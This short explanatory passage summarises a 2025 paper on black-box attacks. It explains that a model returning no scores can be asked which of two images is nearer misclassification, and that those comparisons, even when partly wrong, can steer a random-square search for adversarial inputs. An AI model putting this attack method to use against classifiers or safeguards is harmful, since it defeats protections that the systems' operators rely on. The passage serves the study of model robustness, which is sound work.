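A system that returns no scores may still reveal which of two images is closer to being misclassified. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, found that such comparisons can guide a search with random squares even when some of them are wrong. This confirms that the method needs only the order of the losses, not their values.
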